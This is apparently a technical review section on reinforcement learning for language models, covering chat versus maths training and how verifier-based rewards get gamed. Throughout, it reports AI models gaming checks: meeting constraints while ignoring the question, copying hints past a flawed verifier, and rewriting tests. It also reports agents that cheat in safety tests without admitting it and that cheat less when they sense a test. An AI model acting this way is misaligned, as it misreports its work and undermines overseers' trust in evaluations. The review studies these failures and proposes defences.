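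The AlpacaEval scores are also less stable than they look. In the chat-only run, the score rose from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third of training. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same final answers, it gave that policy only 21.9 and still ranked it above the policy trained on maths, but by 13 points instead of 31. On Arena-Hard, the mixed runs scored only about three points below the chat-only run, which suggests that mixing reduces chat quality much less than the AlpacaEval scores imply.

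### What could explain the disagreement

The two experiments differ in nearly every part of the chat-only run:

| | Lanchantin and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 chat model, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3 base model, 4 billion |
| Reward model | Athene, 8 billion | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion |
| Algorithm | DPO on fresh answers | PPO |
| Chat prompts | 1,000 | 5,000 |
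| Prompts per batch × batches | 32 × up to 1,500 | 1,024 × 60 |
| Updates to the policy's weights | Up to 1,500 | 240 |
| Change on MATH500 | −12.4 | +7.6 |

The starting model explains some of the gain, because a base model often fails to finish an answer cleanly. Before chat training, the Qwen3 model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 1.4% afterwards. Yin and colleagues attribute the maths gains to better reasoning, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of answers. But they counted answers that broke down into repetition as reasoning errors, so part of that fall may come from the model learning to stop. Most of the gain also appeared early, with a run on only 1,000 chat prompts reaching 76.4.

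However, the starting model can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers repeated their chat-only training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model, its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2, so a Llama model that has already had chat training doesn't necessarily lose its maths ability. NVIDIA's models had also been extensively fine-tuned, and training against a reward model on prompts without maths or competitive programming raised their AIME 2025 scores by 0.7 to 3.5 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes such gains to shorter, less repetitive answers, which leave more room to finish the reasoning.

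The reward model is a more promising explanation. The researchers who used Athene reported that it was biased towards length, while the Skywork developers had carefully cleaned their comparisons. Yin and colleagues tried three Skywork models of different sizes, and chat training with each raised the MATH500 score to between 78.6 and 80.0. But all three were trained on the same data, so this doesn't show what would happen with Athene.

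The amount of training may matter just as much. Both experiments used the same learning rate for the policy, but the Llama policy could receive six times as many updates and trained on each chat prompt up to 48 times, compared with about 12 for the Qwen policy. The Qwen policy's maths accuracy was still rising slightly at the end, so training may have stopped before damage began. The algorithms could also contribute, since DPO learned only from the most extreme pair of answers in each group. The published maths scores for the Llama chat-only policy are for DPO alone, so the effect of the algorithm can't be separated from that of the reward model.

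The most likely explanation, though still a guess, is heavier training against a weaker reward model. Training the Llama 3.1 model with each reward model, under otherwise identical settings, would show the effect of the reward model, and saving checkpoints during training would show the effect of training for longer. Until somebody does this, developers can't assume that chat training will harm or help maths, and should measure maths accuracy on the policy they are training.

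### Whether chat or maths should come last

In the Llama experiment, the last stage determined the policy's maths ability. Training on maths after chat restored accuracy to 54.7, while training on chat after maths reduced it to 33.3, lower than before any training. But the final chat stage used a DPO penalty weight of 0.01 and a fixed reference model, whereas the final maths stage used a weight of 0.1 and regularly replaced the reference model. Some of the difference may therefore come from how freely each stage could change the policy.

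In the Qwen experiment, by contrast, training on maths and then chat produced the highest MATH500 score, 83.2, while the opposite order produced 80.4. Finishing with maths lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, but finishing with checkable questions from many subjects left it at 60.4. A broad set of checkable tasks may be less likely to undo what the policy learned from chat. The two-stage runs had twice as much training as the mixed ones, which could explain their higher scores.

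The second reinforcement learning stage described in *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400. It used rules to reward correct answers in maths, code and logic. For general prompts, it scored responses with either a helpfulness or a safety reward model, depending on which dataset the prompt came from. It also rewarded the policy for reasoning in the right language on both kinds of prompt. DeepSeek kept the preference stage short to avoid reward hacking, but the safe length depends on the reward model and the size of each update, so 400 steps won't necessarily be safe in other training runs.

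NVIDIA did the opposite, training against the reward model first, for about 800 steps, and then running separate verifier stages for precise instructions, maths, code and software engineering. Its developers argue that reinforcement learning is fairly resistant to forgetting, because the policy keeps producing its own answers and useful old habits still earn reward, but they accept that forgetting can still happen when two rewards conflict.

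Their own results include such a conflict. Training against the reward model raised Arena-Hard scores by 18 to 20 points, but scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell by about 21 points in two models and by more than 12 in the third. The next stage, which used a verifier for instructions, greatly improved the IFEval scores again but slightly lowered those on Arena-Hard. When the developers put the instruction stage before the reward model stage, the results were much worse.

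Other developers avoid choosing an order. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) argues that training on one domain after another erodes earlier gains, so its developers mixed reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in every stage and adjusted the shares from stage to stage. Others train a separate policy for each domain, then combine the policies by averaging their weights or training one model on their outputs. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) lists well-known models built each way and notes that their developers offer little analysis of the choice.

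Mixing in checkable tasks throughout training is a reasonable default, because it doesn't depend on a later stage to repair damage. If separate stages are more convenient, it seems safest not to finish with a long one in which only the reward model supplies rewards. Such a stage was harmless with Qwen but did considerable damage with Llama.

### Whether mixing reduces over-optimisation

Mixing in checkable tasks reduces training against the reward model only if they replace some of the open-ended ones. Replacing half of 100,000 chat prompts with maths problems halves the number of updates that depend on the reward model, while adding 100,000 maths problems to the same chat prompts leaves that number unchanged. Stopping chat training earlier may give the same benefit as replacement.

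*Olmo 3* reports the most direct evidence that mixing helps. When its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy only to follow precise instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Training on the full mixture produced a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The developers credit the AI judge's reward with keeping the chat answers well formed. Here the open-ended reward limited the damage from optimising for a verifier, the reverse of what happened with Llama.

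They also found that the training reward in each domain was lower in the mixed run than in a run on that domain alone, while scores on separate tests were similar or better. They suggest that mixing may prevent some reward hacking. That is plausible, but a mixed run also has fewer updates on each domain, so its training reward would probably be lower at the same step even without hacking. Comparing the runs after the same number of chat prompts would help separate the two explanations.

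A longer run shows that mixing doesn't remove the conflict. The developers extended training of their 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same mixture, without a KL penalty on any kind of prompt.

| 32-billion-parameter model | Before reinforcement learning | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
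| AlpacaEval | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Maths and instruction following kept improving while the AlpacaEval score fell by nearly 10 points. Evaluations of the same model typically varied by only about 1.2 points. The training judge's scores may have stopped matching the test judge's, or training on four-fifths of the prompts may have made the policy worse at conversation. Only human comparisons could show whether people would also prefer the earlier answers.

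A developer can directly test whether mixing helps by training two policies on the same number of chat prompts and adding checkable tasks for only one of them. People then compare the two policies' answers to open-ended prompts that involve no maths or code. Matching the chat training would show whether the checkable tasks themselves help, and excluding maths and code would prevent better problem solving from being mistaken for better judgement of open-ended answers.

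### Accuracy as a warning sign

Checkable tasks can reveal over-optimisation even if the policy never trains on them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, scores on competitive programming problems fell while the reward rose, which revealed reward hacking.

But training on a checkable task makes it less useful for detecting over-optimisation. In the mixed Llama run, the verifier kept maths accuracy high, so MATH500 scores would not have revealed it if the policy had been exploiting the reward model on chat prompts. A developer who mixes maths into training can hold out another kind of checkable task, such as factual questions or logic puzzles, and test each checkpoint on that.

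A policy can become more flattering or long-winded without getting worse at logic puzzles, so steady accuracy on the unused tasks doesn't show that the reward model is sound.

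## How rewards from checkable tasks are gamed

A verifier's mark is still only a proxy for success at the task. The tests for a program may miss the inputs on which it fails. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, which found that 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect fix. A verifier can also be right about everything it checks but check only part of what the user asked for.

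### Meeting the constraint and ignoring the question

An answer can meet every formal constraint without addressing the question. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model for more than 200 internal applications at the company T-Tech. One prompt asked how many people in a random sample of 250 Americans would have allergies, given that one in five Americans does. The response had to be an acrostic, with the first letters of its lines spelling "EXAMPLE". The model wrote only the seven letters, each on its own line. An acrostic check can accept that response, even though it omits the correct answer, 50.

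The reward for using software tools had a different loophole. It required an exact match with the expected tool call, and the policy learned to make a call whenever it was unsure. The developers did not change the reward, but added training examples in which none of the available tools fitted the request.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five set-ups, rewarding each answer only for the constraints it met. On average, the score for meeting constraints rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. On prompts where the trained model passed a check that the starting model had failed, quality dropped by 2.05 points.

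Much larger models do the same. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks from the verifier. Three AI judges gave this reply 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the constraint. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version trained with verifiers met more constraints but gave worse answers than the one trained with DPO. Olmo's mixture of tasks did not prevent this loss of quality. All these quality ratings come from AI judges, though people would almost certainly rate DeepSeek's reply poorly too.

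### A checker that reads two digits out of twelve

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a deliberately flawed verifier to study how a verifier's mistakes spread. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing them, such as 1 → 12 and 2 → 21, which turns 122112 into 12 21 21 12 12 21. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits and at least one earlier mistake, so copying the hint earned full reward for a wrong answer.

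The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters on demonstrations, of which about 30% solved the problem, 30% copied the hint and 40% gave an answer that the verifier would reject. They then trained the model for 20 rounds on the verifier's reward, without a KL penalty, and repeated this with five random seeds.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the verifier accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
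| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |

All five runs moved towards copying hints rather than solving the tasks correctly. The verifier did not discourage this, because it gave both the same reward.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can replace right answers with wrong ones while the reward rises almost to its maximum. It isn't evidence about sound verifiers, because copying the hint would have earned no reward if the verifier had checked all twelve digits. The researchers also put the shortcut in every prompt and taught the model to use it beforehand, so the model didn't have to discover it.

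The result also depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. Moya and colleagues ran a simpler simulation in which the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of the answers. If half of the accepted answers were wrong, correctness fell from the beginning. If 30% were wrong, it rose for a while and then fell. With 10%, it was still rising when the simulation ended, so a rare error may do no visible harm in a short run.

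They also prove a limit on what a developer can learn from the training records. The verifier gives the same marks, and the policy gets the same updates, whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. A monitor that uses only those records would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases, and collecting more marks from the same verifier wouldn't help. But the proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about what a correct answer looks like, and developers usually have some. At T-Tech, for example, answers became sharply shorter as the reward rose. A developer who knows that a question about allergies can't be answered in seven letters would find that suspicious.

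### Written criteria marked by a model

For open-ended questions, some developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt. An AI judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This method falls between a verifier and a reward model, because the standard is explicit but a model applies it. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured these two problems separately in medical and science experiments.

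To measure the judge's errors, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three stronger AI models checked the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. The table shows the weighted share that all three rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
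| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria when grading the starting model's answers. These rates aren't directly comparable with the table, which counts only new credits, but they show why a judge's error rate before training can be falsely reassuring.

In about 36% of the mistakes, the answer met only some parts of a criterion with several parts. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting up criteria with several parts looks like an easy precaution, though the researchers didn't test it.

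The second problem remained even with the strong judge. The three checking models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they compared medical answers using the criteria, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared answers without the criteria. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness.

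The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something. A policy can score higher on such a rubric by adding claims, even if some are false. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, but a developer can add up a rubric's weights before training to check for the same imbalance.

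The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric, then measure how much the policy's probability of producing those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. This drop shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the three checking models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but it probably can't detect criteria missing from the rubric, because with the strong judge the drop kept shrinking even as the answers got worse overall.

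### Effects beyond the task

A model that learns to exploit a flawed verifier may also start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) linked learning to cheat in training with broader misalignment. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an August 2026 Anthropic study also found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to do worse things. A July 2026 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, covers a related concern called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model tries to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, so it could exploit a verifier it had never encountered in training.

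The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that AI agents often hard-code the answers to automated tests or tamper with the tests, and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Asking a model afterwards isn't a dependable way to detect cheating, since AISI found that the models didn't consistently admit to attempting it. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

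Newer results are more encouraging for some companies. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat or cause damage to reach its goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated or caused damage 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This compares the two companies' models with other companies' models, not with their own older ones, although InternetUA presents it as their newest models cheating far less.

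*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested two versions of Claude Fable in an environment built to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Version 5.1 took it in 57% of runs and version 5.2 in 34%. With an extra line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. The newer version cheated less in both conditions, but an obvious test may greatly understate how often it cheats elsewhere. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

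### Auditing the verifier

A developer can test a verifier before using it to train a model, by writing pairs of answers of known quality and counting how often the verifier prefers the worse one. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for a task in which a model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. They could calculate which facts justified each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

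One verifier checked only whether the facts in an explanation were sufficient to justify the decision. It ranked the worse explanation higher in 21% of pairs because it did not penalise irrelevant facts. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against it learned to add such facts, and one explanation cited eight when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

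A second verifier checked only the decision to allow or block, and was no better than chance at choosing the better explanation. Training against it taught the policy almost nothing, since nearly every answer already had the decision right. The audit therefore predicted the kind of failure, but couldn't reliably predict its severity, which varied when the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings.

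Audits can also continue during training. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues gave each accepted answer a fixed chance of a full check, then adjusted the policy to make the errors they found less likely. When they checked every accepted answer, 97.2% of the policy's final answers were correct, compared with 2.2% without these checks. When they checked a quarter, which took only 72 checks per run, 95.2% were correct.

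The method includes a mathematical correction that keeps the adjustment from slowing the rise in acceptance. Without this correction, the policy learned more slowly but ended at 98.4% and 96.1%, so most of the benefit came from the checks themselves. However, the checks were always right, and there was one obvious error to find. People auditing long programs would miss errors and need many more checks.

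### Adding a score for quality

Tsymboi and colleagues repaired their instruction-following reward with a reward model. If V is the verifier's reward, the new reward is

- V + 1 if the answer passes and the reward model scores it above a threshold;
- V − 0.5 if it passes but scores at or below the threshold;
- V if it fails.

The threshold for each prompt is the average score of eight answers from a much larger model. If a pass is worth 1 point and a failure 0, a good answer that passes gets 2 and an empty answer that passes gets 0.5. The empty answer still scores higher than a helpful one that misses the constraint, so the fix works best when the policy sometimes produces answers that are helpful and also meet the constraint.

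With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter policy followed 80.2% of the instructions in a Russian test, up from 76.5% before reinforcement learning. With a penalty from an AI judge that rated answers from 1 to 10, it followed 76.4%. These figures measure how often answers met the constraints, not how useful they were. For the 32-billion-parameter version, AI judges' scores for general answers rose from 92.5 to 94.9 on one test and fell from 66.0 to 64.3 on another, so the policy had at least not started writing bare letters.

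A quality score also brings back the reward model's weaknesses. When the same developers trained a policy for general chat on the reward model's score alone, the policy lengthened its answers by adding questions and answering them. The developers needed a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty to stop this.

Other developers have had an AI judge check whether the answer serves the user's intent, which also means running a second model throughout training. Yoon and colleagues' alternative, CALIF, uses the reference model that training with a KL penalty already needs:

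1. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. It then calculates how probable each of these answers would be as a reply to the question alone, averaged over the length of the answer. The first result sets a floor and the second a ceiling.
3. During training, an answer that meets at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its own probability lies between the two.
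4. An answer below the floor gets the verifier's reward without the bonus. An answer above the ceiling gets nothing.

A column of letters is an improbable reply to a question about allergies, so it gets no bonus. The ceiling is there because rewarding probable text without one led the policy to repeat phrases, which makes text very predictable. CALIF raised the average constraint score from 27.0 to 34.6 and kept quality at 4.6. That gain is less than half of what the verifier alone produced, but much of the verifier's gain came from worse answers. On three other benchmarks, where AI judges scored answers against written criteria, the CALIF policies beat their starting models on 40 of 45 measures, compared with 14 for policies trained on the verifier alone.

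### Demonstrations and hidden tests

Demonstrations of good work can teach a policy qualities that a verifier doesn't check. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's answers. The reward for an answer is the verifier's score, 1 or 0, multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, however human it looks, and a right answer gets little if it looks unlike the demonstrations. The discriminator continues to train alongside the policy.

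On a bug-fixing task with fixes written by people, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs despite instructions in the prompt not to. On a story-writing task, a policy trained only on an AI judge's preferences gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. With human stories as demonstrations, the policy stayed much closer to the human range and won almost as many of the judge's comparisons.

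The researchers tested reward hacking with a number puzzle in which the policy returned both a solution and the file of tests used to check it. The reward came from running the solution against those tests, so the policy could pass by rewriting them. Policies trained on this reward cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, they cheated 1% of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating began to spread early in training but then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

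OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote the demonstrations for the puzzle, and it cheated in one in ten of them. The method evidently works despite some bad examples, but it can't discourage a trick that is as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's answers. Damani and colleagues also warn that training two models against each other can be unstable.

A simpler repair for this trick is to keep the tests where the policy can't edit them, and this should come first. In a comparison run, the researchers based the reward on an untouched copy of the tests, and that policy was slightly more accurate than the one trained with the discriminator. A developer can also keep a second set of tests out of the reward to detect gaming, much like the held-out tasks in mixed training. The second set has to cover different cases, because tests with the same gaps as the first set would accept the same wrong answers.
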